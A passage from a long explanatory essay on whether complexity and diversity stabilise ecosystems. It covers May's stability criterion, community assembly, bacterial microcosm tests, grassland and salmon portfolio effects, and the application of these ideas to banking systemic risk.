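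The hawks could avoid this by cutting their take to 5 a year, but only if they did so within about the first 18 years, while there are still at least 35 partridges. Below that number, even the reduced total catch of 9 a year is too many. The example is harsh because it keeps the catch constant as partridges become scarce, when real predators would find fewer of them. But it shows why a predator's ability to switch is not enough to protect a food web. The predator must also leave the new prey before that prey is too rare to recover, and after losing its main food it may have no better prey to switch to.

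*Robustness of rigid and adaptive networks to species loss* (2017) found a similar effect in simulations based on 60 real ecological networks. Early species losses caused more further extinctions when consumers could switch foods than when they could not. A consumer that had lost its food could act like an invader and overexploit what remained. Yet Valdovinos and colleagues list several earlier models in which adaptive foragers made food webs more robust to species loss. Most of those models let consumers redistribute their effort continuously, so predators could move off a prey species when it became rare.

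Speed is a less consistent explanation. Kondoh found that faster adaptation increased persistence, but in Tarantino's simulations speed hardly mattered. Speed may also have a drawback. According to a commentary on *Evolution and consequences of plastic foraging behavior in consumer-resource ecosystems*, a model of consumers in a changing environment, flexible behaviour helps consumers quickly but can weaken the genetic adaptation they will need later.

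### The rule of adjustment

How species decide when to switch can matter as much as how fast they switch. *Adaptive foraging does not always lead to more complex food webs* replaced the switching rule common in earlier studies with a diet-choice model and let the species differ in their parameters. With these changes, adaptive foraging no longer reliably increased the number of surviving species.

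In a diet-choice model, a predator ranks its prey by the energy they yield per hour of handling, and takes a poorer prey only if this raises its total intake. Suppose a rabbit yields 10 units per hour of handling and a vole 4. A fox that gains 5 units an hour from rabbits alone should ignore voles. If rabbits become so rare that it gains only 3, it should eat voles too, but still take every rabbit it meets. Being rare therefore gives rabbits little relief, and the voles keep the foxes numerous enough to go on hunting the rabbits.

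Links that respond to abundance create a feedback that May's fixed random matrix omits. This feedback stabilizes a community when it reduces the pressure on species that are becoming rare, but it can destabilize one when a new food source keeps a predator abundant while its prey disappear.

The same is true when prey adjust their defences. In a 2007 model, Kondoh compared general defences, which work against all predators, with defences against particular ones. With general defences, communities with more potential links were less persistent, because prey defending themselves against common predators also kept rare ones from feeding. With specific defences, prey can relax their defence against a predator that has become rare, which lets it recover. Persistence then rose with the number of potential links at first, but fell once competition among the many predators outweighed this benefit.

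Ecologists have much less evidence on how often either outcome occurs in nature. *Network rewiring conserves the topology of drought-impaired food webs* (Ma, Kratina and colleagues, 2025) points out that droughts can remove or replace many freshwater species while the structure of the food web often changes surprisingly little. This suggests that the surviving species form new links, but it doesn't show that those links protect the community. The hawks' switch to partridges would also have kept their food web looking intact for most of the 25 years before the web collapsed.

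## How do large ecosystems come to exist if random ones are unstable?

May assumed an equilibrium with every species already present, but natural communities form gradually, as species arrive from elsewhere and either establish themselves or die out. A random set of species usually loses some members even when its complexity is well below May's threshold for instability. The survivors are not a random sample of the species that arrived, and they can form a stable community even when the full set could not.

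### Extinction without instability

The first meadow can lose a species without becoming unstable. Its equilibrium was feasible, with both grasses at a positive abundance of 1. Suppose the second grass's growth rate on open ground falls from 3 to 1 while competition stays the same. The equations then balance only at x = 5/3 and y = −1/3, which is not feasible, so the second grass dies out and the first settles at 1.5. A few new seeds of the second grass would grow at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so that grass cannot return.

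Both grasses survive as long as neither one's growth rate is more than twice the other's. Stronger competition narrows this range. If each unit of a grass lowered its competitor's rate by 1.8 instead of 1, the slower one would die out if the other's growth rate were about 11% higher.

In a large random community, the species most at risk is the one that the others happen to harm most overall. Suppose every species affects every other, with a mean effect of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.05, and each has a growth rate and self-limitation of 1. May's criterion allows 400 such species. But with only 100, the equilibrium abundances have a standard deviation of about 0.58 around an average of 1. About 4% of these abundances fall below zero, so about four species cannot survive.

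Roberts wrote about feasibility in 1974, two years after May's paper, but a precise threshold for large random communities came much later. Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, review a proof by Bizeul and Najim that, in the notation used here, every species is likely to survive only if

σ√(SC) < d/√(2 ln S).

This is May's criterion with a stricter limit. The factor √(2 ln S) is roughly how many standard deviations the lowest of S random abundances lies below the average. It is about 3.0 for 100 species, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million, so the gap between the two limits widens slowly as communities grow. In the example, the formula gives a limit of about 51 species, compared with May's 400.

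The threshold is sharp only if all species have the same growth rate. If growth rates differ, the change from full survival to some extinction occurs over a range of interaction strengths.

### How assembly selects the survivors

In ecology, assembly is the formation of a community from a pool of potential members. Post and Pimm (1983) and Law and Morton (1996), among others, modelled it. Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, calculated what assembly does to a large random pool. He used Lotka–Volterra equations and drew the interactions among all species in the pool at random, but let the dynamics determine which species survived. The final community also had to resist invasion by every species in the pool that had died out.

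His method adds one new species to a large community. The residents' combined effect on the newcomer is a sum of many small random numbers, so it follows a normal distribution. The newcomer survives if its own growth outweighs any harm from the residents. Since it comes from the same distribution as the other species, its chance of survival must equal the share of the pool that survived. Solving the resulting equations gives that share.

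Applied to the example, with effects drawn independently, the equations give these results:

| Species in the pool | Share that survives | Survivors | σ√S among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 96 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 85% | 170 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 68% | 272 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 50% | 400 | 1.00 |

A pool of 800 species is twice as large as May's criterion allows, but half the species die out, leaving a community exactly at his limit of σ√S = 1. (For the largest pool, the average effect must be slightly competitive, or abundances would grow without bound.) Assembly therefore explains how a community can end up within May's limit, but it does not raise the limit.

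There is not yet a full mathematical proof of these shares. Akjouj and colleagues report a proof that the outcome is unique and stable, under conditions that in this example cover pools of up to about 200 species. They found that simulations with 1,000 species closely matched the predicted shares, including at interaction strengths the proof does not cover.

Surviving species tend to compete less and to have higher carrying capacities (the abundances they would reach alone). In a small example from Bunin's paper, the pool has five species with a carrying capacity of 0.05, one with 1 and one with 4. Each unit of one species lowers the abundance that every other species can reach by 0.2. Only the last two species survive, so the average carrying capacity rises from 0.75 in the pool to 2.5 in the community.

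The survivors coexist because of how their interactions relate to their abundances, not because they compete less on average. Bunin tested this by building artificial communities of the same size. When he drew their interactions at random from the pool, only some of the species persisted. Matching the survivors' distribution of interaction strengths hardly helped, while reproducing the correlations between interactions that share a species helped in some cases. Almost all the species persisted only when he also matched interactions to abundances, so that, for example, two abundant species usually competed less with each other than average.

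This complicates the search for stabilizing patterns in real networks. Bunin's pool had no structure, but the interactions among its survivors were correlated and had a nested pattern, with the strongest competition concentrated among the rarest species. An ecologist who finds such a pattern in the field therefore cannot assume that it reflects a special way of life, such as sharing pollinators, because the extinction of species that could not persist alongside the others can also produce it.

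### One equilibrium or many

In the table, the outcome does not depend on which species arrive first. Bunin found that this changes when the pool's σ√S exceeds √2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is again the correlation between the two effects in a pair and self-limitation is 1. Half the pool survives at this boundary, so the survivors are exactly at the stability limit that *Stability of large ecological communities* gives for correlated effects. Beyond it, the same pool can produce different communities, depending on arrival order or starting abundances.

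The model can behave in three ways, which physicists call phases by analogy with ice, water and steam. In the first phase, it has a single stable equilibrium. In the second, it has several possible long-run outcomes, which may be equilibria or continuing fluctuations. In the third, abundances grow without limit, and the equations stop being realistic. *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) illustrates the first two phases with simulations of 100 species and independent effects. The populations always settled at the same abundances when σ√S was 1, but fluctuated chaotically when it was 2, above the boundary of about 1.41 between the two phases.

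*Marginally Stable Equilibria in Critical Ecosystems* (Biroli, Bunin and Cammarota, 2017) studies the second phase when the two species in each pair affect each other equally. Such a community behaves like a ball rolling downhill, where each valley bottom is a stable equilibrium. There is one valley when interactions are weak or uniform and many when they are strong and varied, although a pool of about 100 species may have only a few.

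All the valleys in this second phase have nearly flat directions at the bottom. This means the leading eigenvalue of the community matrix is just below zero, so at least one pattern of disturbance fades extremely slowly. Biroli and colleagues suggest that this property, called marginal stability, may explain why many systems, including economies, appear to be on the edge of instability.

They found that species die out until the survivors reach May's limit, and that starting with a larger pool does not change that limit. If the two species in each pair affect each other equally and σ is 0.05, about 100 species survive from a pool of 200. About 100 also survive from a pool of 400 or 800, although they may be different species.

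Observing one species at a time would not reveal how close the community is to instability. Throughout this phase of the model, a small lasting change in a species' own growing conditions changes its abundance by twice as much as it would if the species lived alone. The extreme sensitivity appears only when many species shift together, so Biroli and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the fluctuations of different species are linked over time.

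They also expect slow recovery, dependence on history, and avalanches of extinctions and invasions after small disturbances. They expect chaos if the two species in a pair affect each other unequally. These expectations come largely from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms push one another in conflicting directions. The paper does not test these expectations in an ecosystem.

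Marginal stability may also require that demographic noise, the chance variation in births and deaths, is low. *Properties of equilibria and glassy phases of the random Lotka-Volterra model* (2020) adds this noise to the model. Several equilibria appeared once the noise was low enough, but marginal stability appeared only when it was even lower.

The order of the phases can depend on how many partners each species has. *Interaction networks in persistent Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) finds the same three phases when species interact through a network. But in *Local and collective transitions in sparsely-interacting ecological communities* (2021), where each species has few competitors and all competition is equally strong, the community has a single equilibrium only when every species survives. Alternative equilibria therefore appear as soon as the first species goes extinct, whereas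 in Bunin's model extinctions come first.

### Tests with bacteria

Bacteria are convenient for testing these predictions because researchers can choose which species to combine and change how strongly those species interact. In what they describe as the first direct test, Hu, Amor and colleagues assembled bacterial communities in the laboratory, varying both the number of species in the pool and the strength of their interactions (*Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*, 2022).

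As either one increased, the communities went through three phases in the predicted order. At first, all the species coexisted at a stable equilibrium, then some died out while the rest remained stable, and finally the survivors' abundances kept fluctuating. The first change corresponds to the loss of feasibility and the second to the loss of stability, so extinctions came before instability, as in Bunin's model.

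Fluctuations and high diversity also supported each other, possibly because a species that would lose out under constant conditions can recover whenever its strongest competitors become scarce. A community with an unstable equilibrium therefore does not have to have fewer species.

Hu told MIT News that a community's diversity and dynamics may be predictable from the size of the species pool and the statistics of the interactions, without knowing every biological mechanism. The order of the phases supports this, but it doesn't show that the random Lotka–Volterra model is the right one, because Hu and colleagues found the same order in a model where bacteria affect one another by changing the acidity of their surroundings. They note that the order is typical of models with many species but need not hold in models with few.

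A follow-up experiment, *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms*, tested whether the same community could end up in different states. The researchers assembled about 100 communities from a collection of 54 soil bacteria and started each one from several different sets of abundances. They weakened interactions by lowering nutrient concentrations. When the species pool was small and interactions were weak, a community reached the same equilibrium from every starting point. With larger pools and stronger interactions, the same community could reach several outcomes under identical conditions, some stable and some fluctuating.

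Not all of these alternative outcomes came from complexity. The communities fell into two groups, one acidic with little biomass and one alkaline with much more, and some communities could end up in either. Acidity affects every species at once, so a model of many independent random interactions does not describe this split. Some communities also had alternative sets of species abundances within the acidic or alkaline state, which fits the random model better. Changing the nutrients may also have changed more than the strength of interactions, so the experiments test the order of the phases better than they test the formulas for the phase boundaries.

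### New invaders and sudden losses

A community formed by assembly has resisted only the species in its own pool, under the conditions in which it formed, so a newcomer from outside the pool may still get in. If the newcomer's interactions come from the same random distribution as those of the pool, Bunin's method gives its chance of success as the share of the original pool that survived. In the table, a newcomer would succeed 96% of the time in the community from the pool of 100 species and 50% of the time in the one from the pool of 800, even though that community had eliminated 400 species.

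Experiments support the link between survival and invasion. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) found that invaders succeeded less often when the species pool was larger and interactions were stronger. But among communities assembled in the same environment, those with fluctuating abundances were more diverse and easier to invade. Elton had argued the opposite, that more diverse communities resist invaders better.

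*Emergent behaviors in complex microbial ecosystems*, a summary of Hu's dissertation research, reports that a community was easier to invade when a larger share of its resident species had survived, and that this rule fits both findings. When interactions were strong, newcomers were also less likely to establish themselves than species in the original pool had been. Part of the residents' advantage may therefore come from having arrived first.

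A community that has survived assembly can still lose species later. In the example, about two of the 96 survivors from the smallest pool have less than a tenth of the average abundance, compared with about 25 of the 400 survivors from the pool of 800. A slight lasting change in growing conditions could eliminate several of these rare species, even if the community has only one equilibrium and returns to it after every brief disturbance.

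When a community has several possible equilibria, it can also lose species abruptly, because a disturbance or an invader can move it to an equilibrium with different species. Bunin points out that such a community may never reach a final state that no species in the pool can invade. Each invasion can instead move it to another equilibrium.

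## Does diversity make an ecosystem's total output steadier?

A community's total output can stay steady even when the populations of its species fluctuate widely. To test whether diversity steadies that total, ecologists have mainly used grassland, where they can sow a chosen number of species and weigh what grows.

### The Minnesota plots

In *Biodiversity and Stability in Grasslands*, David Tilman and John Downing (1994) used an 11-year study of Minnesota grassland, some native and some regrowing after disturbance. The study happened to include the worst drought in 50 years, in 1987 and 1988. Plots that had more plant species before the drought lost less of their growth and recovered more fully. The relationship was curved, so losing one species made more difference in a plot with few species than in one with many.

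According to the University of Maryland's *Diversity and Stability*, Tilman found in a 1996 paper that total biomass varied less from year to year in species-rich plots, while the abundance of individual species varied more.

But Tilman and Downing had not chosen how many species grew in each plot. The number differed largely because the plots had received different amounts of nitrogen fertilizer, which helps a few fast-growing plants crowd out the rest. The species-poor plots might have suffered in the drought because of the kinds of plants that fertilizer favours, rather than because they had few species. Huston (1997) re-evaluated three types of biodiversity experiment in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments* and argued that such "hidden treatments" had caused the gains in productivity and stability that others credited to diversity.

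Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, could answer this objection because they had set the number of species themselves. In 1994 and 1995 the team sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species. They randomly assigned each plot a number of species, then randomly drew the species from a list of 18. Every plot received the same total weight of seed. The team weeded the plots several times a year, burned them each spring, and clipped and weighed strips of vegetation each August from 1996 to 2005. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over those ten years.

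The team measured stability as the mean divided by the standard deviation, the inverse of the coefficient of variation. Total biomass was about 70% more stable in plots with 16 species than in plots with one, equivalent to a coefficient of variation about 41% lower. But individual species became less stable as the number of sown species rose. The result for total biomass held whether the team measured stability over two, five or ten years. It also held when they counted only the species that made up 90% of a plot's biomass, so it did not depend on sown species that had since dwindled.

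Like more diverse plots, plots with more root mass were steadier, probably because roots store nutrients and energy that carry plants through bad years. Plots with legumes were slightly less steady.

### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment rules out differences in soil or fertilizer, but plots may still be treated differently depending on their diversity. Weeds invade species-poor plots more easily, so those plots may need more weeding, which disturbs the soil. Tilman and colleagues found no significant effect of weed biomass on stability. Guo (2011), in *Seed size- and density-related hidden treatments in common biodiversity experiments*, reanalysed four experiments and concluded that sowing more seeds on more diverse plots accounted for some of their extra growth. This is less of a concern in Minnesota, since plots sown with equal weights of randomly chosen species should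 receive about the same number of seeds on average, regardless of how many species are sown.

A more serious possibility is that diverse plots do well because they are more likely to contain one outstanding species. With 18 species on the list, a plot sown with 16 of them has an 89% chance of containing any particular one, compared with 6% for a plot sown with a single species. Tilman, Reich and colleagues tested this idea for productivity in the same plots in *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment*. Many of the high-diversity plots produced more than the best monoculture, which one outstanding species could not have achieved alone. Hector (2007), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem functioning*, reports that legumes played an important role in BIODEPTH, a set of European grassland experiments, but that diverse plots' greater chance of containing legumes did not generally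 explain the pattern. Both results make it less likely that a single species explains the steadier total, but they don't test this directly because they concern how much grew.

### The portfolio effect

An ecosystem's total output can become steadier as species are added, even if the species don't interact. Doak and colleagues (1998) argued in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* that the total's variability will essentially always fall with more species, because some species' good years offset others' bad years. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, because owning shares in many companies steadies an investor's returns in the same way.

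The size of the effect depends on how closely the species rise and fall together. Suppose a community has n species, each with mean biomass m and standard deviation s, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs², so

variance of the total = ns²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

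The mean of the total is nm. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

CV of the total = (s/m) × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n).

If the species were independent, ρ would be zero and this would be (s/m)/√n. The effective number is the number of independent species that would give the same result as the correlated ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

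| Correlation ρ | Effective number of 10 species | CV of their total if each species' CV is 50% | Effective number of 100 species | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16% | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 37% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 45% | 1.247 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between species is 0.5, going from ten species to a hundred makes total output barely steadier, and two independent species would be steadier than any number of species with that correlation. The derivation doesn't depend on biology, so it also applies to the averaged errors of several AI models.

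Negative correlations steady the total even more. The two grasses that alternated between 150 and 50 units had a correlation of −1, which makes the variance of their total zero. But many species cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. Among ten species, the average correlation between pairs cannot fall below −1/9.

### Why each species becomes less steady

The derivation assumes that each species' coefficient of variation stays the same as species are added. In the Minnesota plots, it rose, because each species is less abundant when more species share a plot, and scarce species vary more relative to their mean. Tilman and colleagues found that a species' variance was proportional to its mean biomass raised to the power 1.6.

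Suppose a grass growing alone has a mean biomass of 100 grams and a coefficient of variation of 20%. If 16 species share the same 100 grams equally, each has a mean of 6.25 grams. Under the 1.6 rule, in which variance is proportional to the mean raised to the power 1.6, each species then has a coefficient of variation of about 35%. If the species vary independently, the coefficient of variation of their total is about 9%. Splitting the biomass therefore makes the total steadier, even though each species is less steady. If the power were 1, splitting the biomass would not make the total steadier.

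Tilman and colleagues measured a smaller gain, equivalent to a fall from 20% to about 12%. Real mixtures are less steady than calculated if a few species dominate or if a dry summer hurts most species at once.

A second cause was that mixtures produced more biomass. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species averaged 180% more biomass than monocultures. A higher mean lowers the coefficient of variation unless fluctuations grow in proportion. Tilman and colleagues found no sign of a third possible cause, in which species increasingly offset one another's changes as diversity rises. The sum of covariances between species did not depend on the number of species.

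### Salmon in Alaska and California

The portfolio effect also works within a species. The millions of sockeye salmon that return each year to rivers and lakes around Bristol Bay in Alaska form several hundred distinct populations. Some streams suit the fish better in wet years and others in dry years, and populations differ in how long their fish spend in fresh water and at sea. In 2010, Daniel Schindler and his colleagues analysed about 50 years of records. They calculated that managers can expect to close the fishery once every 20 or 30 years, but might have to close it every two or three years without this diversity, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*.

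Carlson and Satterthwaite report in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex* that the coefficient of variation was 41% to 77% lower for the whole bay than for individual stocks. The bay's several hundred populations therefore reduce variability about as much as 3 to 19 independent stocks of equal size would, which is enough to make fishery closures about ten times rarer.

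Carlson and Satterthwaite studied a less fortunate case, the autumn run of Chinook salmon in California's Central Valley. In 2008 managers closed that fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. If five rivers had equally large runs that varied independently, their combined run would have a coefficient of variation 55% lower than a single river's. For the five rivers studied in the Sacramento basin, the reduction was 38%. For four rivers in the smaller San Joaquin basin, it was 27%, compared with the 50% expected if their runs were equally large and independent.

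Combining the two basins made total returns barely steadier, because returns to the Sacramento were typically about ten times as large as those to the other basin. The coefficient of variation was 0.44 for the Sacramento rivers together and 0.43 for all nine rivers. Even if the basins had been independent, it would have fallen only to about 0.41, because a relatively small population does little to smooth the total, however differently it behaves.

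Correlations between the rivers were also stronger in the last 25 years of the study than in the first 25. Dams had cut salmon off from varied spawning grounds, and years of moving fish between hatcheries had left the autumn-run populations genetically indistinguishable. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found the same trend in the Snake River basin, where more than 90% of Chinook populations became more synchronized over 40 years as hatchery production increased. Bristol Bay, which has few hatcheries, showed no such trend. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of hatcheries from those of dams and other changes, but they show that a fishery can keep all its populations and still lose much of the stability that comes from averaging across them.

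### Two kinds of insurance

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, proposed the insurance hypothesis, the idea that when an ecosystem has many species, some are likely to keep functioning if others fail. In their model, diversity made productivity vary less over time (the buffering effect) and raised its average (the performance-enhancing effect).

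Suppose one grass would yield 150 units in a wet year and 50 in a dry year if it covered a whole meadow, and another would yield 50 in a wet year and 150 in a dry year. Either grass alone averages 100, but its yield swings with the weather. If each always covers half the meadow, the total is 100 every year, which is steadier but no higher on average. If the grass that suits the weather spreads to 80% of the ground each year, the total is 130 every year, which is both steadier and higher on average than either grass alone.

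The higher average depends on the grasses responding in time. If wet and dry years alternate and the grasses spread one year late, the wrong grass always covers 80% of the meadow. The yield is then 70 every year, which is steady but lower than either grass would average alone.

*Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance in Marine Bacterioplankton Communities* reports an experiment on marine bacteria under fluctuating conditions. More diverse communities had higher average abundance and production, and their production varied less. The researchers did not assess whether the species preferred different conditions, so they could not show that such preferences caused these benefits.

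### Different responses matter more than the number of species

Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, derived what controls the variability of the total in a model of competing species. When the species differ only in how they respond to the weather,

CV² = (φE² + D²/N)/(r(2 − r)).

E is how strongly the weather affects each species' growth, D is the strength of chance variation in births and deaths, N is the total biomass, and r is each species' growth rate when rare. φ is one divided by the effective number, and equals (1 + (S − 1)ρ)/S, where ρ is now the average correlation between species' responses to the weather.

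Species richness changes the effect of the weather only through φ. If all the species respond identically, φ is 1, and a hundred species buffer total output against the weather no better than one does. Replacing a near-duplicate with a species that does well in different years can steady the total more than adding many more near-duplicates. Ecologists call such differences in how species respond "response diversity".

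More species can also make total output steadier by raising total biomass, which makes chance births and deaths matter less. Loreau and de Mazancourt expect this to be most important in small plots. Most experiments use small plots, so part of the benefit they find may not carry over to a whole prairie.

Competition does not reliably steady an ecosystem's total output, even though competitors can take up the resources a declining species leaves. In one of Loreau and de Mazancourt's simulations, strong competition moved the correlation between two species from about 0 to −0.74. But it also made each species fluctuate more, and the coefficient of variation of the total rose from 0.028 to 0.043. They found some exceptions, mainly when one species recovers from disturbances much faster than the other.

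The model also helps interpret the Minnesota results. Covariances between species' biomasses reflect competition and past events as well as the weather, so the lack of a trend in the Minnesota covariances doesn't show that response diversity was unimportant there.

### Droughts, floods and warming

Diversity can make an ecosystem steadier in ordinary years without protecting it in an extreme one. In an experiment by Pfisterer and Schmid, which Tilman and colleagues discuss, the more diverse plots were steadier over the four years before an eight-week drought. The drought then destroyed about the same proportion of plant biomass at every level of diversity. Diverse plots had more biomass to begin with, so they lost more in absolute terms. For example, if a less diverse plot falls from 100 grams to 70 and a more diverse one from 250 to 175, both lose 30%, but the more diverse plot loses 75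 grams instead of 30. Pfisterer and Schmid judged by absolute losses and concluded that diversity had lowered resistance to drought.

A larger body of evidence favours diversity. In 2015, Forest Isbell and colleagues combined results from 46 grassland sites and graded each year's climate on a five-point scale from extremely dry to extremely wet. Fondriest's *Biodiversity Promotes Grassland Survival During Climate Extremes* (2015) reports that productivity changed by about 50% during climate events in plots with one or two species, and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32. Diversity had no detectable effect on how fully growth recovered a year later. The benefit across these sites therefore came from resistance to climate events, whereas Tilman and Downing had also found better recovery.

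Diversity can raise one kind of stability while lowering another. Frank Pennekamp and colleagues showed this in *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability* (2018), using 690 small laboratory communities of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms. Communities with more species had a steadier total biomass over time but less resistance to warming. Averaging across species offers little protection when a change such as warming pushes most of them in the same direction. That alone would not make diverse communities less resistant than simple ones, so something else must have lowered their resistance.

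### How these results fit with May's

May's criterion concerns every population and these experiments concern a total, but a single model can show both at once. Suppose several grasses compete, each with a growth rate of 1 per year when rare, and each grass harms every other half as much as it limits itself. Weather affects each grass independently, and a grass growing alone has a coefficient of variation of 5%. For small fluctuations, the Lotka–Volterra equations give these results:

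| Number of species | Time for a disturbance to the total to halve | Time for a shift between species to halve | CV of each species | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | – | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.7 years | 3.5 years | 10% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 0.7 years | 11.8 years | 20% | 1.25% |

Adding species to the meadow makes its total output steadier, because the weather's effects on different species average out. The total returns to equilibrium after a disturbance as quickly as before. But shifts in the balance between species fade more slowly as species are added, so each population fluctuates further from its equilibrium. May's criterion is about the leading eigenvalue, which measures how quickly these shifts fade, so by that measure the meadow becomes less resilient.

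In this example, all pairs of species compete equally, so the eigenvalue approaches zero without crossing it. In May's random communities the interactions vary, and some shifts start to grow once the community is large enough. The experiments offer little evidence about that threshold, because they covered a few dozen plant species at most and none was designed to measure a community matrix. Steady hay production in a 16-species plot therefore doesn't contradict May.

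Instability in individual populations can still make the total less steady eventually, if it drives species extinct. If 16 equally abundant species respond independently to the weather and half of them die out, the total's coefficient of variation rises by about 41%, provided the survivors make up the lost biomass and each varies as much relative to its mean as before. The rise is larger if the lost species are the ones that did well in years when the others did badly.

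## What happened when May's result was applied to banks and economies?

Ecologists named the portfolio effect after an investment practice, and economists later borrowed from ecology. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran a joint study of systemic risk, the risk that the whole financial system fails rather than a single bank. *Ecology for bankers* (2008), by May, Levin and Sugihara, gave a brief overview of the study. In 2011, after the global financial crisis, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England went further in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* and drew policy advice from the comparison between ecosystems and banking.

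Haldane and May recalled May's criterion and argued that banking had also become too complex to be stable. Perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades had come from claims within the financial sector. Much of this growth involved derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Haldane and May discuss a model by Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo in which derivatives trading became unstable once there were enough different kinds of derivatives. Beyond that point, a tiny change in the premium banks required could cause large swings in trading volume.

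### When links spread losses and when they dilute them

Haldane and May used a simple model of banks rather than calculating a community matrix for them. In the model, all banks are the same size and each has the same number of lenders and borrowers. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes.

In this model, more links can make banking safer. Suppose every bank has capital of 4, and one bank fails owing 20 to other banks and repays none of it. If it borrowed equally from four banks, each loses 5 and fails too. If it borrowed equally from ten, each loses only 2 and survives. But if every bank had capital of only 1.5, all ten lenders would fail, rather than the four in the less connected system.

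Losses can also spread by routes other than unpaid loans. A failing bank may sell its assets quickly, which lowers their value for every other bank that holds them. A bank that is short of cash may call in its loans, which forces its borrowers to call in theirs. Whether more links between banks help therefore depends on the kind of link. Loan losses shrink as more lenders share them, but falling asset prices do more damage as more banks fail, and a shortage of cash can pass from bank to bank without shrinking. Haldane and May thought falling asset prices were almost surely a more important source of contagion than unpaid loans.

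They also recommended modularity, such as separating risky trading from ordinary banking, so that a failure in one part cannot spread to the rest. Ecologists later found modularity less beneficial than this advice suggests. Splitting banks into groups also does little to protect them from falling prices if every group owns the same kinds of assets.

### Safe banks that fail together

Haldane and May also warned that banks had become too alike, drawing partly on work that Beale and colleagues were then preparing. A bank lowers its own risk by holding many kinds of assets, but if every bank does this, they all end up with similar holdings and may fail at the same time.

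A simple example has two banks and two assets. Each asset is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 at the end of the year, independently of the other. A bank fails if its holdings end up worth less than 10.

| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 75% of one and 25% of the other, in opposite proportions | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
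| Half of each asset | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Each bank is safest when it splits its money evenly, but if both do this, the chance that both fail is twice as high as when they hold one asset each. Moving from a 75–25 split to an even one cuts each bank's own risk of failure by a quarter but raises the risk of joint failure by half.

The best arrangement for society depends on how much more a joint failure costs than a single one. If it costs less than 4 times as much, the banks should have identical holdings. Between 4 and 46 times, they should diversify in opposite proportions, and above 46 times, each should hold a single asset. An economy can usually absorb one bank failure, but many at once can cause a recession, so regulators have reason to want banks to differ more than the banks would choose to.

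Haldane and May had only tentative evidence that similarity contributed to the crisis. Before the crisis, banks had come to rely on the same sources of funding, complex securities and models of risk. The five largest banks had concentrated their assets over the previous decade, whereas the top five hedge funds had not and were in much less trouble. But this compares only ten institutions, and banks differ from hedge funds in many other ways.

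### The dispute over analogy

Two commentaries in the same issue of *Nature* disagreed about the comparison. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson warned that a tiny change in a network model's assumptions, or in what counts as a link, can turn a stable system into an unstable one. He added that links in financial markets can change on the same timescale as the things they connect, and that standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for this. He wanted such models tested rigorously against financial data before anyone based policy on them. Caccioli and his colleagues had also cautioned that their derivatives model was abstract and that its relevance to real markets depended on estimates nobody had made.

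The economist Thomas Lux defended the models in *Network theory is sorely required*. He thought banks were unlike predators and prey, but argued that similar patterns of connection can produce similar behaviour in very different systems. Economists had mostly modelled a single typical bank or investor, and regulators had supervised banks one at a time, so neither could explain why the failure of one investment bank, Lehman Brothers, nearly brought down the rest in 2008. Studies of lending between banks had already found network structures known to be vulnerable to shocks.

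Johnson's warning applies to Haldane and May's own model, where extra links are protective if they are loans but harmful if they are shared assets. Lux's point is also sound, since supervising banks one by one assumes that their connections don't matter, and nobody had tested that assumption either. Johnson and Lux largely agreed on what to do next. Lux called for researchers to measure the actual links between banks and study how banks choose them.

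### A matrix made from loans

In *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016), Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues avoided much of the problem with analogy by deriving their matrix from banks' balance sheets. Each entry Λᵢⱼ is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, divided by bank i's equity. If a bank with equity of 10 has lent 30 to another, the entry is 3. The entries in a bank's row add up to its interbank leverage.

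A lender can lose money before its borrower fails, because accounting rules require it to lower the stated value of some loans when the borrower becomes less likely to repay. If hᵢ is the share of its equity that bank i has lost, then

hᵢ(t + 1) = hᵢ(1) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ p(hⱼ(t)).

Here hᵢ(1) is the loss from the initial shock, and p is the probability that a borrower will default, given how much equity it has lost. The formula assumes that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. If they recover half, every entry is halved.

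The system is stable if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1. May's limit was zero because his matrix describes rates of change and includes self-limitation. Here the matrix describes how losses pass from one round to the next, so if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, each round eventually adds smaller losses than the one before.

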